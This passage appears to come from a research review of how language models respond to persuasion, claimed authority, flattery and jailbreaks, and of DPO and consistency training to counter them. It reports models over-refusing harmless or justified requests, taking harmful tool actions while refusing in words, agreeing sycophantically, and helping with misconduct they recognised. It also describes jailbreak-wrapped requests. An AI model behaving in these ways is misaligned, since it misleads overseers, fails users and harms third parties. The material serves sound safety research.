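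In a further condition, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. This raised compliance with the small request in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but lowered it significantly in five other models. All nine models complied more after refusing a request on the same topic than after refusing one on another topic, although for some the difference was very small. Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their own refusals. A model that has refused to present a ranking as fact can still give an opinion without contradicting itself, but giving even a smaller portion of forbidden instructions would contradict a refusal to provide them. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that compliance fell because models had noticed one.

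An ordinary factual question on the same topic lowered compliance in every model, by 17.8 points on average. This matters for testing framed requests, because five of the nine models would appear to react differently to the retreat if researchers compared it with a conversation that opens with small talk rather than with a direct request.

The technique produced no significant gain on requests from public test sets that six of the models had sometimes refused. Opus 5, which gained the most on opinions, lost 13.3 points. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan had 265 of them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. The content requested mattered far more than the order of the requests.

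### Pressure on models that can take actions

An assistant with access to a company's systems can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models with 21 simulated workplace tools, such as ones for filtering job applicants and deleting files. In each of 108 scenarios, a user asks for something clearly wrong, like excluding applicants because of their sex. The researchers measured compliance with these requests by counting harmful actions.

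They ran every scenario in five languages, with and without an added sentence of pressure, and under two system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). The neutral prompt described the assistant's job, and the ethical one also told it to refuse unethical requests. The full design had 194,400 trials.

| Added sentence | Harmful actions, neutral prompt | Harmful actions, ethical prompt |
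|---|---|---|
| None | 12.27% | 2.35% |
| Colleagues all do it | 10.68% | 1.74% |
| There is a deadline | 14.03% | 2.49% |
| A superior wants it | 14.76% | 3.04% |
| It extends something already approved | 15.02% | 3.14% |
| The legal department has approved it | 15.10% | 3.79% |

Claimed legal approval raised the rate of harmful actions the most under both system prompts, but by less than three percentage points. The appeal to colleagues lowered the rate. Bonás and colleagues suggest that models may recognize a familiar manipulation, but the experiment can't show that they do. The system prompt had a much larger effect than any of these sentences, with harmful actions rising from 2.76% of trials under the ethical prompt to 13.64% under the neutral one.

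These effects look much smaller than those in the persuasion study, partly because the models usually refused. When the researchers allowed for differences among models, an appeal to a superior multiplied the odds of a harmful action by about 1.4 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.8). The authority cue in the persuasion study multiplied the odds by about 1.6. The two cues may therefore be similar in strength, even though the appeal to a superior added 2.5 percentage points and the authority cue added 10.

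The averages also hide large differences among models. Six open models account for about three-quarters of all the harmful actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took none in 6,480 trials each, and GPT-5 mini took three. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini were both susceptible in the persuasion study, which used borderline requests, so a model can resist pressure when a request is plainly wrong and still give in when it is borderline. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 harmless tasks that the researchers set as a check, so at least its zero wasn't due to an inability to use the tools.

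Bonás and colleagues found no reliable evidence that pressure works better in some languages than in others. None of their 40 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A language model wrote the pressure sentences, and bilingual people did not check them systematically, so the pressure may not have been equally strong in each language. The study did not test flattery.

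They found that in 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words but carried out the harmful action anyway. The shop's assistant, for example, could write a courteous refusal and still send the address. A test that looked only at the text would count this as a refusal.

### Claimed legal roles and over-refusal

Unverifiable claims of authority can also make models less helpful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so every refusal was an over-refusal. It compared the bare requests with versions in which the user claims to be a defense lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court.

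The claimed roles increased refusals by a factor of 2 to 20. The increase was significant for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus but not for Qwen 3, which refused only 21 of the bare requests. On average, claiming to work for a supreme court caused more refusals than claiming to be a lawyer. For Gemma and Apertus, both claims caused more refusals than an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions.

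The effect varies by language. In French, the supreme-court claim raised Llama's refusal rate from about 17% to 46% and Apertus's from about 2% to 25%. In German, Llama's rate rose even further, but Apertus's rose only from 2% to 4%. Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme-court claim, Llama's refusal rate across three languages rose from 19.0% to 40.3%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it.

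Kucherenko and colleagues did not test a claimed role unrelated to law. The models may have reacted to the mention of lawyers and courts, which often appears alongside talk of crime, rather than to the claim of authority. A user who claimed to be a baker would have been a useful comparison. Their paper cites a 2026 cybersecurity study by Campbell and others in which telling models that a task was authorized also increased refusals, so the pattern may not be limited to law.

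"Resistance to false authority" would describe this behavior poorly, because a model can refuse a real lawyer's innocent question and still help a manager discriminate against applicants. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B were also tested in Lumen-bench, where they took harmful actions in 24% and 42% of trials.

### Reasons for breaking a rule

Users often explain why they want an exception, and sometimes the reason is good. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected 1,290 invented cases in which someone asks for help getting round a rule. In most of them, the user describes circumstances that undermine the rule. For example, the body that made the rule may have lacked the authority to make it, or may have applied it retroactively. In the control cases, the rule is fair and properly applied.

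Across 18 model configurations, models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with good grounds for an exception, including replies that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels without giving the help requested. They helped in the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so a good reason made models more likely to help. The difference was larger, at 33.3 percentage points, when the answer required no knowledge that might be dangerous in itself, but models still declined 59.6% of those requests.

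Pattison and colleagues found that in 57.5% of the cases with good grounds, models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, often before declining. The automated judge tended to find such discussion where human reviewers saw none, so the true share is probably lower. Extra reasoning did not increase how often GPT-5.4 helped, which was 9.7% of cases with reasoning and 9.9% without it. GPT-5.4 is the only large model for which the paper gives both figures.

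Pattison and colleagues judge refusals by a moral standard. A developer's safety policy might tell a model to stay out of disputes about whether a rule is fair, and many of these refusals would then comply with the policy and not count as over-refusal. The researchers also treat each user's story as true, but a real assistant could not check it, and a model that accepted every such story would be easy to deceive. Grok 4 helped most often in the cases with good grounds, at 58.0%, but it also helped in 33.5% of the control cases. GPT-5.4 mini helped least often in the cases with good grounds, at 7.7%. The researchers conclude that no model both helped generously in deserving cases and refused firmly in the others.

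### Rewording requests for help with misconduct

A model may refuse a request less often because the wording hides what is wrong with it, or because the model detects the problem and helps anyway. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, tried to separate these explanations with 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct, such as leaving a damaging fact out of a description of methods. They asked eight models to carry out each request and, in a separate conversation, to classify whether doing so would be misconduct.

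For the most covert wordings, models identified 91% of the requests as misconduct but refused only about a third, so failure to recognize misconduct can't explain most of the compliance. However, the models also labeled about one in four legitimate requests as misconduct, so part of the 91% may reflect a tendency to answer yes when asked about wrongdoing. The judgment also came in a separate conversation, so it doesn't show that the model considered the problem while writing its answer. Models differed greatly here too, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 helping with 5.9% of the requests it had identified as misconduct, covert or not, and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

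The researchers then had a language model rewrite some requests, changing one feature at a time, and kept 116 rewrites that passed their checks. Models still recognized at least 94% of these as misconduct.

| Change to the request | Rewrites | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the act is acceptable instead of ordering it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| State the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
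| State the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Give better writing as the goal instead of misleading others | 13 | 44% | 41% |

The largest change is the least informative about framing, because it makes the model's task easier as well as changing the wording. A user who asks whether an act is acceptable wants a judgment, and saying no is the natural way to avoid endorsing the act. The results for hidden facts and motives are better evidence, because the user still wants the same text. They suggest that users get more help when they say less about what they are doing. Changing the stated goal had no clear effect, but 13 rewrites are too few to rule one out.

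As in Lumen-bench, instructions had a larger effect than most changes to the request. When Meguimtsop and Acuna told models to assess each request for misconduct before answering, refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, and refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6%. With a list of research-integrity principles instead, the two rates were 86% and 4%. A developer can add such instructions without retraining the model, but their effect varied between models. When told to assess requests first, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 86% of the most covert requests, while Llama 4 Maverick refused only 31%.

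### User profiles and agreement with claims

Many assistants store information about a user and add it to later conversations, which can influence a response even if the user applies no pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of an invented person to draw inappropriate agreement from the model. They measured agreement with claims that needed correction or qualification, and tested no prohibited requests.

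A one-paragraph profile of that person, placed directly before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that models respond to the match between the person and the claim rather than to the presence of a profile.

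The researchers also varied what came between the profile and the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 3.87 points after a long technical conversation, and by 1.82 points after a long conversation with the same invented person. The second conversation may already contain much of the information in the profile, or the profile may have less influence when it is further from the message. A long technical conversation without any profile lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, so length alone doesn't make models more agreeable.

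The user's manner was associated with a larger difference than the profile. With no added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The messages also differed in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for profiles, where the message stayed the same. The profile result is easier for the shop's developer to act on, because the developer can't choose how customers write but can leave the profile out when the assistant has to check a claim against the shop's records.

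## Training experiments with preference pairs that contain pressure

Developers can train a model to resist flattery or claimed authority by adding messages that use these tactics to the training data and rewarding responses that don't give in. Experiments with such preference pairs have made models much harder to sway, but have also often made them reject valid corrections, especially when the pairs did not include cases where the model should change its position. Most of these experiments measured agreement with false claims, and only a few involved harmful requests.

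### Building the pairs

The developer writes the pressure into the prompt and marks the response that holds firm as the better one. The developer then adds pairs in which the better response changes course. For the online shop, the set might include these:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| User praises the assistant and asks for another customer's address | Thanks the user and declines | Thanks the user and gives the address |
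| User says they are a police officer and asks for the address | Explains where to send a legal request | Gives the address |
| User insists that a parcel came on Thursday, but the records show Tuesday | Keeps to Tuesday | Agrees on Thursday |
| User says the same, and the courier's system now shows Thursday | Accepts the correction | Keeps to Tuesday |
| A customer whom the shop's software has logged in asks for the address on their own order | Gives the address | Declines |

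Without the last two pairs, a model could satisfy all the others by never changing its answer and never giving out an address.

The rejected response determines what the model learns to avoid. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) describes training AI counselors to avoid giving in to the client, confronting the client, or both, depending on which of these failures the rejected responses show. If the shop's rejected responses were all disclosures and also all unusually warm, the model might learn to be cold.

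One way to avoid this is to make the two responses nearly identical. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that lead therapy exercises with autistic children. In this setting, a model is sycophantic if it affirms a child's wrong answer or follows the child off the topic. The researchers had another language model rewrite a model's response with as few changes as possible, so that one version was sycophantic and the other was not. They trained three models on 912 such pairs.

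A human expert judged 57 to 65% of responses free of sycophancy before this training, 80 to 88% after ordinary DPO, and 89 to 93% after a version of DPO that gave more weight to the edited words. The test prompts came from the same procedure as the training prompts, so the gains might be smaller with real children. The study did not test harmful requests.

### One pair through the DPO loss

DPO trains the preferred response, A, to gain ground on the rejected one, B. If the margin, m, is how much log p(A) has gained on log p(B) since training began, the loss for the pair is

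loss = −log σ(β × m)

where σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z).

In the police officer's pair, A explains where to send a legal request and B gives the address. The table tracks this pair with β set to 0.1, a common value. The last column lists σ(−β × m), the factor that scales how strongly the pair still changes the model.

| Stage | Change in log p(A) | Change in log p(B) | Margin | Loss | Remaining strength |
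|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Early in training | +2 | −8 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Late in training | +5 | −25 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Another possible outcome | −5 | −35 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the good response is less likely than at the start, yet the loss is as low as in the row above. DPO rewards only the difference, so the model may become more likely to give a third response that nobody judged. Some developers therefore add a term that rewards the probability of the good response itself.

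The loss also doesn't account for which response was more likely at the start. Suppose the starting model's log-probability for the disclosure was 40 higher than for the refusal. When training reaches a margin of 30, it looks almost finished, but the disclosure's log-probability is still 10 higher, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely as the refusal.

Something like this may have happened to a small Brazilian Portuguese model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own responses. A developer should therefore judge preference training by what the model writes, and may first need supervised fine-tuning to make refusals reasonably likely.

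### Resist-only, accept-only and balanced data

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models argue about trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, which branched into a tree of possible conversations. The persuader used logic, emotion or a claim to credibility, and the listener followed an instruction to be either receptive or resistant.

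Each reply earned a point if it gave the right answer, plus a point for every right answer in the branches that followed it. When two alternative replies gave different answers, the one with the higher score became the preferred response. A reply that just said "I disagree" could be preferred if it led to the right answer later. The researchers balanced the pairs so that resisting and accepting were equally common, then ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, followed by DPO.

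They compared this with training on only one kind of pair. The table shows how often each model kept a correct answer under misleading persuasion and how often it accepted a valid correction.

| Training data | Mistral 7B: kept | Mistral 7B: accepted | Llama 3.1 8B: kept | Llama 3.1 8B: accepted | Llama 3.1 70B: kept | Llama 3.1 70B: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
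| Accept-only | 21% | 63% | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Resist-only | 65% | 22% | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Balanced | 53% | 59% | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Resist-only training cut the acceptance of corrections by about two-thirds or more in every model. In the largest model, it didn't improve resistance. Some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. On a separate set of trivia questions, the resist-only 70B model averaged 44% accuracy before anyone challenged it, compared with 73% for the untrained model.

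Balanced training gave the best overall result in all three models. It also carried over to questions from other sources, where an adversary argued for a false answer. The 70B model adopted the falsehood 61% of the time before training and 23% after balanced training. Resist-only training lowered this to 15%, so anyone who measured only resistance would have chosen the model with the worse overall result.

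Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model decided whether to change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted the decision about 96% of the time. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. The model had therefore learned to choose the answer it found more plausible, which works for trivia because plausible answers tend to be true. This would help much less when a user claims to be a police officer, because the model can't work out who is typing from what it learned in training.

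### Safety questions under repeated persuasion

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to safety questions. Its test, DuET-PD, has 1,300 knowledge questions and 946 safety questions, all multiple-choice. The model answers, then receives three rounds of messages that push it toward a wrong answer if its first was right, or toward the right answer if its first was wrong. The messages either just repeat the claim or add one of six appeals, including the endorsement of an expert or an institution. None of the six is flattery, and the authority is always a third party rather than the user.

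The researchers used half of the questions to train Llama 3.1 8B. For each round, GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply, which refuted a misleading appeal or accepted a correct one. Each round produced two pairs:

- One pair preferred the ideal reply to what the model had originally said.
- The other preferred the right answer when the question came up again after that reply.

The resist-only dataset had 24,486 pairs with misleading appeals. The balanced version, called Holistic DPO, added 22,722 pairs with valid corrections. Both also included 1,124 pairs that rewarded the right first answer. The table gives the results on new questions, including those for the untrained model when prompted to be cautious but accept correct information.

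| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Right at first | Right after misleading persuasion | Correct answers abandoned | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety questions** | | | | |
| Untrained | 72.03% | 4.21% | 94.16% | 71.65% |
| Cautious prompt | 72.03% | 13.65% | 81.05% | 87.34% |
| Resist-only | 90.04% | 89.44% | 0.67% | 1.22% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the data | 84.11% | 72.64% | 13.64% | 64.76% |
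| Holistic | 88.98% | 76.54% | 13.98% | 70.33% |
| **Knowledge questions** | | | | |
| Untrained | 37.38% | 1.25% | 96.65% | 98.74% |
| Cautious prompt | 37.38% | 1.96% | 94.77% | 98.60% |
| Resist-only | 36.46% | 34.07% | 6.57% | 14.35% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the data | 37.08% | 10.33% | 72.14% | 92.25% |
| Holistic | 37.54% | 9.93% | 73.54% | 89.44% |

Holistic DPO raised accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. Part of this gain came from better first answers, before any persuasion. If training had improved only the model's resistance to persuasion, accuracy would have been about 62%. The preference pairs that rewarded correct first answers may account for much of the remaining gain.

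The resist-only model did even better under misleading persuasion but accepted almost no valid corrections. On safety questions, this means it nearly always kept a harmful answer when told to drop it. After training, however, models initially got only about 50 of the 472 safety questions wrong, so the acceptance rates are based on few questions.

A model trained on a fifth of the resist-only data (about 5,400 pairs, compared with 48,000 for the Holistic model) did slightly better than the Holistic model on knowledge questions, both in keeping correct answers and in accepting corrections. On safety questions, it resisted equally well but accepted somewhat fewer corrections. These results raise doubts about how much the balancing pairs contributed. They may have helped partly by weakening the push toward resistance, and less by teaching the model to tell good persuasion from bad.

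These safety questions are also easier than refusing a request. The model picks from options such as two dangerous methods and a warning not to try, and is never asked to write harmful instructions. The right answer is always the safe one, so a model that always chose the safest option would get a perfect score. The test measures whether a model agrees with unsafe claims, but it can't detect whether the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

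### When balanced pairs are not enough

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same trade-off with simpler pairs. Some pairs rewarded a model for keeping a correct answer when the user merely objected. Others rewarded it for correcting a wrong answer when given a reference note. The researchers trained four models on each kind of pair and on both together, then tested them on four sets of factual questions.

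In one case, Llama 3.1 8B trained only on the objections abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 54 points less often when given a supporting note. Training on both kinds of pair improved both abilities in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave in before training, improved on both in only one of its four combinations.

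Ma and colleagues suggest that giving in to pressure and accepting evidence rely on many of the same neurons. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in giving in were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. Some overlap is expected, since both tasks require the model to reconsider an answer after a second message, but it helps explain why training that suppresses one tends to suppress the other.

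### Labels that ignore a source's reliability

The labels are another explanation. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, point out that a model should resist bare pressure, update its answer when a reliable source contradicts it, and reject the claim when the source is unreliable. Typical training pairs distinguish only between bare pressure and testimony. If the labels reward following testimony whether or not the source is reliable, the data doesn't teach the model to check the source's reliability.

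Yang and Yeung tested this with artificial problems with two possible answers. The model sees several clues of known reliability, which together determine how confident it should be. A source then asserts the opposite answer and states how often it is right. A source that is right half the time provides no information, so the model should ignore it. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with DPO and varied the weight on the pairs that rewarded updating.

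| Training | Resists bare pressure | Follows a reliable source | Rejects an uninformative source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update weight 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Update weight 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Update weight 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Update weight 1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Update weight 2 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| None, with the rule in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
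| Pairs whose labels depend on reliability | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the weight to make the model follow reliable sources more often, from a rate of 0.00 to 0.97, also makes it reject uninformative ones less often, from 0.85 to 0.00. No weight produces a model that does both well. This training removed the model's partial ability to tell the two kinds of source apart.

The result applies most directly to pairs whose labels ignore reliability. In persuasion-balanced training and Holistic DPO, the labels depend on whether the proposed answer is true, which the model can often judge from its own knowledge. That may be why Holistic DPO worked much better on safety questions, where the model's first answer was usually right, than on knowledge questions, where it was usually wrong.

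### Teaching a model to weigh the source

Yang and Yeung then made the labels depend on the source's stated reliability, r, and on how confident the model should be in its first answer, p. The preferred response changes the answer only if r is greater than p.

Suppose the source is right 75% of the time. If the model's confidence is 0.70, the two answers have these weights:

- **Original answer:** 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, because the source would have to be wrong.
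- **Source's answer:** 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225, because the source would have to be right.

The source's answer now has a probability of 0.225 / 0.400, or 56%, so the model should switch. If the model's confidence is 0.80, the weights are 0.20 and 0.15, which gives the original answer a probability of 57%, so the model should keep it. The source is the same in both cases, so a model can't get both right by memorizing which reliability figures to trust.

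After training on such pairs, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 64% before. When it was more confident, it needed a more reliable source to change its answer. It typically switched only when r exceeded p by about 0.1, so it did not match the rule exactly. It would therefore probably have kept its answer in the 0.70 case as well.

The researchers also tried other ways of teaching the rule:

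- **Stating it in the prompt** raised the untrained model's accuracy to 72%.
- **A different preference-training method** on the same pairs achieved 86%.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** on the preferred responses achieved only 50%, which was worse than no training.

Training on the contrast between better and worse responses thus worked where imitation failed. This is encouraging for preference training, although it comes from one model on artificial problems. The main result did also hold in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy averaged 87%.

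The training also reduced deference to prestige. When the source was a senior expert with an audited accuracy of only 50%, the trained model kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% for the untrained model. But the trained model also too rarely followed an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%, so some of its resistance to the expert may reflect a general tendency to keep its answers.

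### When the stated reliability is false

In these problems the source normally tells the truth about its reliability, but a user who claims a title may not. To test false claims, Yang and Yeung gave the model an independent audit of a source's reliability and then had the source claim a different figure. The trained model followed the audit in 25% of cases, compared with 46% for the untrained one. Training had taught the model to use the figure the source claimed, so a dishonest source could fool it more easily.

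A safety developer could make the same mistake by using preference pairs that reward giving more help to users who state strong credentials. The model may then learn that stating credentials is enough. The person claiming to be a police officer is in effect reporting very high reliability, and the shop's assistant has no audit to check that claim against.

Yang and Yeung suggest that a model would need training cases in which an audit conflicts with a claim. In some pairs for the shop, the user could claim to be the customer who placed an order while the shop's software shows a different account, and the better response would be to go by the software's record. In other pairs, the software would confirm the claim, and the better response would be to help the user.

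The rule also needs changing for safety decisions, because switching whenever r exceeds p is right only when both mistakes are equally bad. If giving an address to an impostor is 99 times as bad as turning away someone entitled to it, the assistant should disclose it only when it is more than 99% sure the person is entitled to it. An unverified claim in a chat is very unlikely to justify that much confidence.

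### Pressure that was not in the training data

Users will try appeals that the developer did not think of, so a good test includes kinds of pressure that were missing from training. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, ran such a test after training with reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Their training prompts contained claims of authority at three levels of intensity. Separate rewards encouraged the model to stay close to the answer it gave without pressure and to change its answer when the evidence in the prompt changed.

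The models had little room to improve on the style of pressure used in training. They kept their position on factual questions 96.1% of the time before training and 97.2% after it. The gains were larger on an unfamiliar test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B went along with the suggestion 71.5% of the time before training and 55.0% after, and four other models improved by a similar amount. The models still went along with the wrong answer in more than half of cases.

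The trained models were no better, however, at challenging a false premise or avoiding moral sycophancy. When users showed strong emotional investment in an opinion, the trained model did slightly worse than the original on one measure. Resistance to claimed authority therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to an appeal to friendship, and a developer should train and test on both. The study measured changes of position and did not test harmful requests.

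### Harmful intentions and free-text answers

A model that writes its own responses has more ways to yield than one that picks a letter. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models on free-text responses to personal dilemmas and to statements of intent to cause harm. They got the preferences from the model itself, without human raters:

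1. The model lists the people whom the user's plan would affect. If a researcher wants to have an AI write their conference reviews, the list might include the authors of the papers and the organizer in charge of the reviews.
2. It writes a range of responses, some of them from those people's points of view, so that at least a few are likely to push back.
3. It judges whether each person, including the user, would find each response acceptable.
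4. A response that everyone accepts becomes the preferred one in a pair with a response that somebody rejects.

The researchers trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that also rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability. Among responses that clearly endorsed or criticized users' harmful intentions, the share that endorsed them fell from 34.4% to 3.4%.

The method is promising because it takes into account the interests of people who are absent from the conversation, such as the customer whose address someone wants. But a model can refuse to endorse a plan and still help with it. For example, the shop's assistant could tell a stalker that tracking someone down is wrong and still supply the address.

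Other researchers have trained models to refuse harmful requests that users disguise. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes multilingual safety training that produced 58,272 preference pairs for the Apertus model. Of these, 5,088 involved harmful requests, including 1,698 that wrapped the request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. The remaining 53,184 pairs involved benign requests that the model should answer, which should help limit over-refusal.

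*MUSE* (2025) applies DPO to conversations that lead toward a harmful answer over several turns. It takes preference pairs from risky intermediate turns as well as from the end. This could help against the commitment tactic, in which the user starts with a milder request. Neither project tests flattery or claimed authority separately, so we can't tell from their results whether preference training removes the effect of those cues.

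Real failures can be hard to collect. Most harmful prompts for Apertus yielded no pair because the model never complied with them, and the developers chose not to borrow harmful answers from other models. If the shop's assistant gives in to one framed request in 1,000, the developer needs about 1,000 responses to find one real failure to train against. Borrowing failures from another model would be quicker, but pairs made from different models can carry unintended signals, as Blank and colleagues found with OLMo 3. The developer could instead edit a refusal so that it discloses the address, much as Lai and colleagues edited their responses. This would keep the two responses similar, but the model would learn to avoid an answer it might never have written.

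## Training experiments with matched plain and framed prompts

A model that gives in to a request accompanied by flattery will often decline the same request made plainly. Consistency training uses the model's response to the plain request as the target for the flattering version. Nobody compares responses, so raters' biases can't affect the training, and the developer doesn't need examples of the model giving in. In one experiment, this training cut a model's compliance with disguised harmful requests from more than half to about 6%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests.

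*Position* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's behavior changes when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter. The method therefore depends on the developer's judgment about which changes should not matter.

### Copying the answer to the plain prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the output version, which has three steps:

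1. The untrained model answers a plain prompt, and the developer records the response, y.
2. The developer adds a cue to the prompt.
3. The developer uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to give y when the cue is present.

The loss for one pair is

loss = −log p(y | prompt with the cue)

For example, a plain prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is and offer the options (A) 4 and (B) 5. The framed prompt adds a sentence before the question saying that a math expert usually picks B. The model answers A to the plain prompt, so A is the target for both. If the framed prompt lowers the probability of A to 60%, the loss is 0.51. Training that raises it to 95% cuts the loss to 0.05. The procedure never checks that A is correct, so if the model had answered B to the plain prompt, the same steps would train it to answer B.

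Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples in which the user suggests an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue favored it. When the cue was a suggested answer, the difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3 on new kinds of questions. For eight cues not in the training data, it fell from 43 points to 27 on average.

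A control model trained on its own answers to plain prompts also improved, to 16 and 38 points. About a third of each gain therefore came from the extra training rather than the pairing. The benefit varied by cue. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model changed a correct answer 17% of the time instead of 50%, but the effect of an argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67 to 59 points.

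When Chua and colleagues used dozens of paraphrases of the suggestion, the effect of the untrained cues fell by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. A developer training against flattery should therefore probably write the praise in many different ways. But Chua and colleagues measured only wrong answers, so their results don't show whether the method works on prohibited requests.

### Matching internal activations

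Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added an activation version. It trains the model to process the framed prompt internally as it would process the plain one:

loss = average of ‖h(framed) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model during training, and h₀ is its activations before training. The average is over all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. In the arithmetic example, these are the question's tokens, since the sentence about the expert comes first.

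Suppose a token's activations were only two numbers instead of thousands. If they are (0.8, −0.2) in the plain prompt and (0.5, 0.2) in the framed one, the squared distance between them is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25. Training reduces this distance without the model having to write a response.

As a test before training, the researchers copied a small Gemma model's activations on the plain prompt into the model while it processed the framed prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training the model to match those activations achieved only 64%.

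### Harmful requests on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues then applied both versions to harmful requests. They wrapped instructions from a public test set in jailbreaks and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This gave 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

One baseline used DPO on the same prompts. The preferred response was the model's answer to the plain request, and the rejected one was its answer to the jailbreak. Another baseline used supervised fine-tuning on refusals written by an older model.

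The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. Attack success is the compliance rate on jailbreak prompts. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and refusing one counts as an over-refusal.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Average | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Average |
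|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 89.5% | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| Output version | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Activation version | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 81.4% | 95.2% | 88.3% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 73.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 85.1% |

The output version nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but Gemini stopped answering about one in five of the harmless requests it had answered before. With the activation version, Gemini kept answering more of the harmless requests, but many more attacks succeeded. Combining the two gave about the same result as the output version alone.

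The over-refusal is to be expected, because every training example ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would fix it, but they didn't test this. Over-refusal was also much milder on the four Gemma models. The output version cut their attack success rates on ClearHarm from 54–89% to 2–34%, while the share of harmless requests they answered fell by only 3 to 5 points.

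DPO did about as well as the output version on Gemini. The two harmless sets together have only 191 requests, so a difference of two points means little. On Gemma, DPO left slightly fewer successful attacks in three of the four models but caused more over-refusal, especially in the largest Gemma 3 model. A model can therefore learn to resist jailbreaks from preference pairs without human raters, as long as it already refuses the plain request.

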